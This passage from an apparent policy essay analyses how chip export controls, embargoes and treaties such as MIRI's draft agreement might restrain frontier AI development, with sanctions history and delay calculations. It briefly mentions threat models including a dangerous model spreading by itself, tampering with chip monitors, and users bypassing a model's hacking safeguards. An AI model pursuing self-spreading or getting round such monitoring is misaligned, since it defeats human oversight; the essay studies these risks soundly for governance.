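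Proponents of these sanctions admit that they may come too late. A superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach may accept enormous temporary losses, even complete isolation, for a chance at total victory. The heaviest penalties also come last, when the target has the most reason to hold out, which makes the problem worse. Withholding chips would still slow the target whatever it believed, but only gradually.

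### A treaty led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead the coalition instead of being its targets. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

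Their draft treaty limits the total number of operations in a training run:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are very low by current standards. The developer with 100,000 B300s in the earlier example performs about 10²⁰ operations a second, so it would reach the ban in under three hours:

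10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10,000 seconds

Companies could keep using the models they already have. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms keep allowing runs of the same size to produce more capable models. Because of these improvements, the treaty also bans research into more capable general AI and more efficient AI chips.

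Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the monitoring threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds

A cheat could try to link many small clusters, so the treaty also bans research into ways of training large models outside monitored sites.

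If one member suspects another, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, can order an inspection, which the host must allow within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can require the country to give up chips and can call for sanctions. Except in an emergency, members are supposed to try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. As a last resort, a member may sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. That member must say what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

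An inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Between those two, the treaty would therefore depend more on their intelligence services and the threat of force than on sanctions.

Sanctions could do much more against everyone else. Iran stayed solvent because China bought its oil, and North Korea had China and Russia to shield it. If China and the United States led the coalition, an outsider would have no comparable customer or protector, and would have trouble buying advanced chips from anyone. In an essay on states outside the treaty, MIRI adds that these states' existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. It also proposes rewarding states that join, such as with access to supervised computing and help with the cost of monitoring.

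The essay cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to treat countries that stay out of the treaty. Both are awkward examples, because North Korea now has dozens of warheads and inspectors have lost track of Iran's uranium. A country outside the treaty would also need few chips to exceed its limit. Nearly 8,900 AI chips reportedly reached Russia through India in 2024, and if they were all H100s, they could exceed the limit in about three days. That would not produce superintelligence, but the small number of chips needed explains why the treaty requires governments to find chips already sold as well as track new ones.

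### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also see superintelligence as a threat to every country, but they doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold. Armed forces want some of the abilities that a moratorium would forbid, and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Scher and colleagues' treaty, published later the same year, partly answers this objection with inspections and an explicit threat of force. The treaty can't remove the military incentive to develop these abilities, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

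Hendrycks and colleagues expect the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to a decisive advantage, its rivals would hack its training runs or, in the worst case, attack its data centres. Chip controls in this strategy are instead meant for terrorist groups and small pariah states, which the threat of retaliation might not deter.

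A follow-up essay, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, says that denying chips to powerful states is worth considering but is not the paper's focus. It argues that controls on smaller actors serve the great powers' interests. The United States should want China to keep track of its AI chips for the same reason it wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material.

Under the proposed system, a seller would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Trusted buyers could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Tamper-evident cameras in data centres would show that the chips were still there. Inspectors would visit the data centres and would also verify that owners had scrapped old chips.

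The chips could also help to enforce the rules. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that responds quickly to a server at a known location must be close to it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that such measurements can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, and that a chip in the wrong country could shut itself down. This would be precise enough to tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not always whether it was in Malaysia or Singapore, and it would not show who was renting the chip.

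They also suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission. This would remove one of the main weaknesses of a chip embargo, which is that the target keeps the chips it has already bought. But American companies design most AI chips, so Washington would probably control the permissions, and middle powers could not use them to switch off American data centres.

### What five countries could withhold from the United States

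Sanctions under the middle-powers treaty would need to hurt the United States, where most frontier AI companies are. The five countries in the first row of the population table control the supply of much of what those companies buy.

| Country | What it could withhold | American alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most advanced AI processors, their packaging and many AI servers | TSMC's factories in Arizona, Intel, and Samsung in Texas |
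| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory; large transformers | Micron, which makes most of its own in Taiwan and Japan |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | None for EUV |
| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals and the machines that apply them; gas turbines | Few for the most advanced chips |
| Germany | Zeiss optics and Trumpf lasers for EUV machines; turbines and transformers | None for the optics |

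Taiwan and South Korea could do damage fastest because they ship the processors and memory that go straight into AI servers. The Netherlands and Germany have the strongest monopolies, but a factory that already has an EUV machine can keep using it until something breaks. A Dutch ban on sales to the United States would affect only factories there. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so the Dutch government could stop them only with Taiwan's cooperation or by cutting off TSMC too.

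The plan therefore depends heavily on Taiwan, which may be the least able to join. Taiwan relies on American weapons and support against China. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it would probably have to apply the treaty's rules without signing, as it did with the sanctions on Russia.

European governments had a reason to consider such measures in January 2026, when President Trump threatened them with tariffs over Greenland. Fortune (2026) reported that the bank Macquarie listed export taxes on chipmaking equipment among Europe's possible responses. Under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, the EU can restrict exports to a country that puts undue pressure on its members. Most of the 27 governments were sceptical about using the instrument even with a member state's territory at stake, according to the Associated Press (2026).

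### How long America's chips would last

Suppose that all five countries did stop their exports. American companies would still own an enormous number of chips. If the five largest owners have kept their 71 per cent share of the world's AI compute, they had about 14 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would deliver:

14,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

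That is 56 times the run with 100,000 B300s. No developer could use all of it, because the chips are spread over many sites and most are in use serving customers. A tenth of it would still be enough for a run more than five times as large as that one.

The chips would also wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors and memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every one of those faults had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been:

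220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 per cent

At that rate, half the chips would still be working after seven years. Old chips may fail more often, but operators can repair some faults and take parts from broken servers.

Losing new chips would matter more than losing old ones. The world's AI compute grew by about a third between January and May 2026, a rate that would multiply it by 2.4 in a year. After one year of a complete embargo, American companies would have about 38 per cent of the computing power they would have had without it, and after two years about 15 per cent. American factories would reduce that shortfall, and better algorithms would offset some of it. If the computing needed for a given ability continued to halve every eight months, AI would keep advancing at roughly half its former pace.

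The embargo would therefore slow American AI considerably without stopping it. The US government would have years to build replacements or break up the coalition.

### What Washington could do in return

American retaliation would be quicker. The United States has several ways to put pressure on the five countries:

- **Security.** It keeps troops in Germany, Japan and South Korea, promises to defend them and the Netherlands, and is Taiwan's main arms supplier.
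- **Finance.** Banks in all five countries need dollars. The Treasury could threaten their American accounts, as it did with banks that dealt with Iran.
- **Cloud services.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, and many companies and public offices could not work without them.
- **Parts.** ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Washington could stop their export, or use the foreign direct product rule against machines that contain American components.

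Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* argues that the dependence is unequal, because the Netherlands has far fewer substitutes for American markets and components than the United States has for Dutch consent. This argument is less convincing here than in an ordinary trade dispute, because the coalition would be trying to stop the growth of AI. If Washington cut off the light sources, ASML could not build EUV machines for anyone, and the world would eventually make fewer AI chips. Threats over troops, banks and cloud services would be much more useful to Washington, because carrying them out would hurt the coalition without advancing its goal.

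Washington could also offer each member a separate deal. In *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure*, Stephen Nagy examines why Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada did not jointly resist Trump's tariff threats. He describes their choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would do better if they cooperated.

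The chip industry gives the coalition some protection against this. When one country breaks an oil embargo, its oil can replace the oil that others withhold. But an AI server needs both a processor and memory. If Taiwan gave in and South Korea did not, Nvidia would have processors but still lack most of the memory for them. A few determined members could therefore keep the embargo effective, but each would face American pressure almost alone.

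Recent experience suggests that some countries would give way. During the 2026 war with Iran, Britain refused to let American forces use its bases, then reversed its decision within a day under pressure, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Shortcomings of US Transactionalism*. Spain closed its airspace to aircraft involved in the strikes, and Italy refused refuelling rights. Those refusals were easier than an embargo would be, because Spain and Italy only had to stay out of an American operation and did not have to give up any exports.

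### The order that withdrew two American models

The US government has shown that it can restrain a leading American developer very quickly. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order not to give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

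Officials feared that someone had bypassed the safeguards that kept users from exploiting the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be transparent and based on technical facts. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases by leading developers.

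The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a specific export. It has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had previously tried to control a model's weights but never the model itself. The department also treated remote access as an export, contrary to its own earlier advice. The order relied partly on rules about foreign military intelligence, which name countries such as China and Russia, but it covered users in Canada too. An Anthropic customer with Canadian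 employees sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). DW reported that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary" framework for the most advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

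Export controls do not normally restrict a company's business at home, but this order did because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. A company with time to check its users' nationality could keep serving Americans, so a similar order might be less effective in future.

The order restricted access to finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones. A longer ban on foreign employees could still have slowed the company's research. Hendrycks and colleagues report that Chinese nationals alone make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. The order lasted less than three weeks, and Washington imposed it by choice. It is good evidence that the American government could help enforce a treaty it had joined. It was also a warning to middle powers that hope to restrain Washington, because customers in Berlin and Tokyo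 lost both models in a single evening.

### Who would go first?

Every country would benefit if others prevented a dangerous superintelligence, but the first to impose sanctions would bear the economic costs immediately. Gabriel Alfour, who helped draft the middle-powers plan, has written that he can hardly imagine a single country taking the lead now, although he thinks it was once possible.

The drafters' main answer is the 20 per cent thresholds, which would let a government sign early and have no obligations until enough others had joined. This spares the first signatories the cost of the embargo, but not the risk of American pressure. Washington could threaten them before the treaty took effect, when they could not yet count on collective retaliation. The heavy penalties the drafters have suggested for members that defect would not help at this stage either. The drafters accept that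 the plan would work only if leaders were deeply convinced of the danger.

Most middle powers currently want more AI. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that Europe, Japan and others could fall irretrievably behind, and recommends using public purchasing to build up their own suppliers. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that middle powers build up their industry and military strength to bargain for access to American AI. They would then try to ensure that a future superintelligence would refuse to be used against them. This strategy offers governments benefits they can show voters, and it needs no embargo. But it depends on the United States keeping control of its AI, which the treaty's supporters doubt.

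Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade governments, since regulators reject far smaller risks from nuclear power. They also propose starting with less burdensome steps, such as transparency, and adding restrictions as political support grows. The argument is reasonable for a leader who accepts the 10 per cent figure, but most leaders don't yet act as if they accept it, and a better schedule of sanctions would not change that.

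### Could sanctions provoke a race or a war?

MIRI acknowledges that a country might rush to build superintelligence if it thought it could finish before others stopped it. Other countries with chips might then abandon the treaty and join the race. A long series of escalating penalties could encourage such a rush, because a government that expects to be isolated next year has a reason to buy chips and start its largest training run now. Chinese companies stockpiled memory chips in 2024 because they likewise expected to be cut off.

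Another difficulty with the middle-powers plan is that an embargo on both the United States and China would probably narrow the American lead. China already makes many of its own AI chips, while American companies depend much more on TSMC and South Korean memory. Officials in Washington might therefore see the embargo as helping China and push their companies to move faster.

The drafters reply that acting early would reduce the danger, because diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough while superintelligence still seemed distant. If that failed, they hope sanctions would at least slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to strengthen their armed forces. That would take a long time, because few of these countries have nuclear weapons, and countries that rely on the United States for their defence could not credibly threaten to bomb data centres in Texas.

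Scher and colleagues respond to the objection that their treaty would lead to war by pointing to its safeguards. Members may use force only to stop the prohibited work, must stop once the threat is gone, and may not seize territory or overthrow a government. MIRI's *Summary* presents inspections, dispute procedures and sanctions as alternatives to fighting. Putting the threat of force in writing could also prevent a war if it persuaded a country not to start the prohibited work. But members may strike pre-emptively on what they consider credible evidence, and the Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards. A mistaken report about a secret data centre could therefore start a war.

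The risk of war would remain if governments rejected both treaties. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China would sabotage each other's most threatening projects anyway. If they are right, inspections could make a conflict less likely by showing each side that the other's data centres were only serving customers. Sanctions would add a step between a complaint and an attack, but they take months or years to work, so a government that believed its rival was weeks from superintelligence would probably skip them.

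## What carries over from the nuclear record to AI

A government that wanted to restrain frontier AI with sanctions could learn from seven earlier campaigns: two against Iran, one against North Korea, two against Moscow and two against China.

| Case | Aim | Chokepoint | Coalition | Target's power to retaliate | Time and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2006–2015 | Denial, then coercion | Dollar banking, tanker insurance, a few special materials | All the main oil buyers | Low | Agreement after almost nine years |
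| Iran, from 2018 | Coercion | Dollar banking | The United States, almost alone | Low until it closed the Strait of Hormuz | No settlement after eight years |
| North Korea, from 2005 | Coercion and denial | Dollar banking, trade with China | The UN, with weak enforcement by China and Russia | Military | About 50 warheads after 20 years |
| Soviet computers, 1950–1991 | Denial | Computers and chipmaking tools | 17 governments, with many exceptions | Low | A lag of 3 to 10 years, mostly for domestic reasons |
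| Russia, from 2022 | Denial | Mostly ordinary chips, which traders could resell | More than 35 governments, without China | Moderate, through gas | Dearer chips, but missile production continues |
| Chinese chipmaking, from 2019 | Denial | EUV lithography | United States, Netherlands, Japan | High, through rare earths | The lag grew from about four years to six |
| Chinese AI, from 2022 | Denial | Advanced chips and their memory | The United States, with suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea | High, through rare earths | Models about seven months behind |

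Seven cases can't establish a rule, but some patterns recur. Denial caused real delay where the target needed something that few countries could make, such as the special steel for Iran's centrifuges or an EUV machine. It failed with valves and ordinary chips, which any trader could buy and resell. AI chips are in the first group because few countries can make them.

Governments under sanctions also supplied their most important programmes first, which worked because those programmes needed little. A missile takes a handful of chips. Frontier AI takes a large share of a country's whole supply, so putting it first helps less. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger had used 11 per cent of all the Ascend 910C chips in existence by August 2026. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of them by the end of March, each worth 0.76 of an H100:

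907,000 × 0.76 ≈ 690,000 H100-equivalents

If Beijing had put all of them in one building, the site would have had about 60 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, a single American site.

The Chinese cases differ most from the nuclear ones in the retaliation column. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, divide the AI industry into layers and judge who leads in each. They find China dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud computing, so each side can hurt the other.

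Elizabeth Heyes of ORF Middle East, a research institute, draws a gloomier conclusion from Iran and China. She argues that technology sanctions rarely isolate a country for long, because states with industry, money and other trading partners adapt. Her main evidence is that China's AI lag shrank from 6.3 years in 2018 to almost nothing. But the 2018 figure is based on the quality of research papers rather than tests of models. She also accepts that Chinese industry might have grown faster without the restrictions, so her evidence shows that China adapted but not how much time it lost.

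### Chips and uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare making AI with making nuclear material. A country mines uranium, processes it and enriches it into reactor fuel or bomb material. In AI, a factory makes chips, and a developer uses them to train a model that may or may not be dangerous. The match is loose because a chip does the processing rather than being the material, which makes it more like a centrifuge, and a data centre more like an enrichment plant.

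Uranium and chips are both physical inputs, but inspectors have to look for them in different ways. Border guards can detect uranium with instruments because it is radioactive, whereas a crate of chips gives off no radiation. Large data centres are easier to find because they need so much cooling. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye saw three groups of nearly identical buildings and left one group out of their estimate because its roofs had too little cooling equipment for AI chips. An enrichment plant can be much less conspicuous, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's is.

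Satellite images can't show what the chips are computing, however. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government would need some scheme for identifying customers to know how China uses its computing power.

AI looks easier to control than nuclear technology when judged by the number of suppliers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, similarly points out that there is one TSMC and one ASML, but there are nine nuclear powers (*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*).

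Civilian use is a bigger obstacle to restraining AI than to restraining nuclear weapons. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes further enrichment, which inspectors have a chance to notice, but a developer can switch chips from answering customers' questions to training a new model by changing the software. Most chips are also used for something other than frontier research. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at a time when the world had about 15 million. Restraining a few companies with a rule that covers every chip would therefore burden many other people.

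A target's existing stocks are also harder to remove in AI than in the nuclear case. Under the JCPOA, Iran shipped most of its low-enriched uranium to Russia. Governments could in principle collect chips in the same way, but not trained models. The best openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. Nobody has found a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

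Sastry and colleagues find no nuclear parallel to the release of a trained AI model. Information about bomb design has spread for decades, but few countries have been able to use it to build a bomb because they still needed fissile material. A released model, by contrast, is a finished product that anyone with a few good chips can run.

The nuclear analogy is weakest on substitution. Better engineering can reduce the uranium needed for a bomb, but only to a minimum set by physics. An AI developer can use older chips, train for longer or find a better algorithm, and there is no known minimum for the compute a given ability requires.

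AI also lacks a line like 90 per cent enrichment. Even in the nuclear case, the line gives inspectors somewhat less warning than it suggests, since uranium at 60 per cent has already had almost 99 per cent of the enrichment work done on it. But inspectors can measure enrichment, and physics connects it to what the material can do. For AI, governments have used the size of a training run as a substitute. Belfield describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP that governments intended to raise over time, so that it would catch only the few largest models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, says the threshold must fall as algorithms improve, because smaller runs will produce equally dangerous models. Each is right for his own purpose, because a regulator needs a rising threshold to watch the leaders but a falling one to prevent a particular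 ability.

### The delay a chip shortage causes

Because chips are a matter of quantity, a shortage causes delay that we can estimate. Suppose that a country's compute would grow by a factor g each year without sanctions, from a starting amount C₀, and that sanctions divide it by k. After t years the country has:

compute under sanctions = C₀ × gᵗ ÷ k

It gets back to C₀, the amount it would have had at the start, when gᵗ equals k. Taking natural logarithms gives:

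delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

With a fourteenfold cut and fourfold yearly growth:

ln 14 ÷ ln 4 = 2.64 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.9 years

The value k = 14 is the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger, but other comparisons give different values. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American advantage in compute at roughly seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one. Somala and Bye found that Nvidia's yearly output is about 25 times Huawei's.

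For g, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the industry's total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which comes to 3.3-fold a year. The delays, in years, are:

| Cut in compute | Growth of 2.6× a year | Growth of 3.3× a year | Growth of 4× a year |
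|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 9-fold | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 14-fold | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25-fold | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the cut, so deeper cuts add relatively little. Going from a sevenfold cut to a 25-fold one would take far stricter enforcement but add only about a year. Fast growth also shortens the delay, because the target makes up a given shortfall sooner.

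These values of k are probably too high for judging export controls. They come from comparing China with the United States, but the right comparison is with what China would have had if the United States had sold it chips freely. China might have built less than the United States even without the controls.

### Better algorithms

A developer can also make up a shortage by getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, and with no growth in chips at all, a fourteenfold cut is made up in:

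ln 14 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 1.03 years

That is only a rough guide, because the 13-fold figure describes the cost of using a model, and cheaper chips probably account for part of it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of such price falls that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Barnett gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for the fall in compute needed for training.

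If e is the yearly gain in efficiency, growth in chips and better algorithms work together:

delay in years = ln k ÷ (ln g + ln e)

If computing power is cut fourteenfold and then grows fourfold a year, the delay is about 13 months when algorithmic efficiency (e) grows threefold a year, eight months when it grows 13-fold and six months when it grows 60-fold. Egan's figure for algorithms, a halving of the computing power needed every eight months, put China about 30 months behind on its own. Including the growth in chips reduces that to 13 months, much closer to the observed gap.

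Wang's figures fit the formula even better. For a sevenfold disadvantage, it gives a lag of about nine months if e is 3 and six months if e is 13, and Wang says the American laboratories lead by six to nine months. Some of this agreement must be luck, because Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and train on the outputs of American models.

Chip sanctions might slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates from the original papers how much compute each took to develop. About half could have been developed on eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation in total, because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic, though some of those required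 many chips for a short test.

Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. His figures leave out failed experiments, the computing power needed to check that an idea works at full scale, and everything the leading companies keep secret. The hardware needed for a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and on that trend it would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. China has far more than that, so his conclusion would probably hold for China even if his figures were far off. It would be less certain for a small country, or under a treaty that left researchers with 16 chips each.

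### Reaching a level and keeping pace

The formula has a different meaning for a government that fears a particular ability and for one that wants a lead.

If the danger is a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, a country under sanctions will build one some months after the leader does, and further sanctions can't take it away. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Chip controls can do little once a model that small has the dangerous ability.

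Sanctions work better for a government that wants to stay ahead. The leader normally benefits from new algorithms too, so it still has k times the target's compute at every date. As long as the sanctions hold k steady, the target stays the same number of months behind. Faster efficiency gains make that lag shorter but don't close it.

The lag may also matter more as AI takes over AI research. Parrack argues that more compute will then mean more artificial researchers, more simultaneous experiments, and more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. If he is right, a chip shortage will slow the growth of everything else, and the formula will understate the delay because it treats g and e as fixed.

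It also assumes that sanctions cut compute by a constant factor, k. A complete embargo stops the target's compute from growing, so the shortfall widens every year, and only better algorithms, smuggling or new factories can reduce it. Under a leaky embargo, k falls as the target learns to evade the restrictions.

Copying makes the relation between leader and follower harder to predict. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing about a tenth of its gap with the leader each month. In his example, the follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less to learn as the gap closes. Gan fitted the model to a scenario and did not measure these numbers, but the mechanism is plausible.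 It implies that restraining the leader also slows everyone who learns from it, while a follower under sanctions can still learn from the leader, its main source of progress.

### Nine years against 3.6 months

The delays in the table range from a little over one year to a little over three. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran eight years and seven months before the JCPOA. An AI negotiation that took that long would last several times as long as the useful delay from a chip embargo.

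Iran's negotiators also faced a problem that stayed much the same. A bomb needed as much enriched uranium in 2015 as in 2006. In AI, the thing under negotiation keeps changing. The research group METR measures this with time horizons, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, these horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Over the 103 months between the first UN sanctions and the JCPOA, that would be:

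103 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 29 doublings

The trend is unlikely to last that long, since 29 doublings would multiply the length of a task by more than 500 million. The interim agreement with Iran offers a more realistic comparison, because Iran accepted it 17 months after the American oil sanctions took effect. In that time, time horizons would double almost five times, from one hour to more than a full day of work, so a demand that negotiators drafted at the start would be badly out of date by the end.

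The 3.6-month doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons were much less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks are mostly in software, so they are a better guide to AI research than to other kinds of work.

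Speed also affects an agreement after both sides have signed it. Gan supposes that two countries pause AI development but keep installing chips, so that their compute doubles every six months. As the pause goes on, a country that cheated could catch up with the frozen frontier faster, and the other side's time to respond falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years. In his example, the burden of monitoring well enough to deter cheating outweighs the value of the agreement from month 19.

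If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 32, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. The exact months depend on values Gan assumed, such as how much each country gains from cooperating. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than the agreement lasts in any of these cases.

This response time is the AI version of Iran's breakout time, which the JCPOA held at about a year by capping both centrifuges and uranium. The response time Gan describes shrinks because nothing caps the chips. An agreement that stopped the growth of compute as well as training would make it shrink much more slowly, though secret work on algorithms could still shorten it.

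### The closing window

Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines whether governments that do nothing now could still restrain AI later. He starts from the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would limit training and require data centres to be monitored. He then lists 15 developments, in four groups, that would make the treaty much harder or impossible to enforce.

| Group | Examples | Can governments reverse it? |
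|---|---|---|
| Losing track of hardware | Smuggled chips, secret military stocks, new factories, tampering with monitors | Two difficult, one reversible |
| Training limits that stop working | Better algorithms, new methods, training across many small sites, failed bans on research | Two almost impossible, two difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer builds one, someone releases or steals it, or it spreads by itself | All three almost impossible |
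| Politics | Dependence on AI, company lobbying, refusal of inspections, no credible penalties, war | Two difficult, three reversible |

These developments make one another worse. For example, better algorithms let a cheat train a dangerous model on fewer chips, so inspectors have to find smaller clusters. If smugglers have already scattered chips around the world, inspectors also have more small clusters to find.

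The range for algorithmic progress makes a great difference to how long governments have. Take a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues' treaty would ban any run above 10²⁴, a hundred times smaller. The compute needed would fall to that level in:

at 3× a year: ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

at 60× a year: ln 100 ÷ ln 60 ≈ 1.1 years

Barnett therefore thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would also require limits on research. These limits would be hardest to enforce if AI systems could do the research themselves.

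He considers it much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being built than to contain it afterwards. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Once it exists, inspectors would have to watch ordinary use on small machines all over the world.

Sanctions can help most with the political problems. Economic pressure can persuade a government to accept inspections or make a threatened penalty believable, but it can't recover a released model or make researchers forget an algorithm. If Barnett is right, sanctions lose much of their value before anyone has tried using them to restrain frontier AI.

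His argument is open to the objection that a warning without a date is hard to act on. Barnett says that there may be no visible point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. He concludes that governments should act early. A sceptical minister could reply that the same reasoning would have justified acting in 2020, or in any other year. The reply has less force against the cheap measures on his list, which would be useful whether or not the window is about to close. He wants governments to:

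- find out where AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location
- encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips
- develop ways to tell training from ordinary use
- require AI companies to report dangerous abilities, and exchange such information with China

Barnett also recommends export controls on chipmaking machines, to keep production in a few places. These controls could backfire, because they have given Chinese toolmakers customers, and a second complete supply chain in the 2030s would be much harder for outsiders to monitor. Sastry and colleagues raised the same concern in 2024. A government that hopes to restrain AI for decades may therefore want to offer China something in return for inspection while China still needs foreign machines.

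### A demand that inspectors can check

The JCPOA set limits that inspectors could measure, including 5,060 working centrifuges and 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. An AI agreement would also need measurable limits, and the best candidates are the number of chips in declared data centres and the size of training runs on them. "No superintelligence" would be a poor demand, because the parties could argue for years about whether a model qualified as superintelligent.

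*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current export controls assume someone can check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it moves through a third country, and stop a buyer from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves do none of this. Chips that report their location could fill part of the gap, but Barnett warns that the monitoring tools are not yet strong enough to withstand an attack by a state. If two rivals didn't trust the tools, they could switch their chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. This would be easy to check but extremely expensive, since the chips would earn nothing.

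Inspectors would also need to protect secrets. Nuclear negotiators developed "information barriers", devices that confirm a warhead is what its owner says it is without revealing the design. Sastry and colleagues hope that similar methods could show that a data centre is following the rules without revealing what it is computing.

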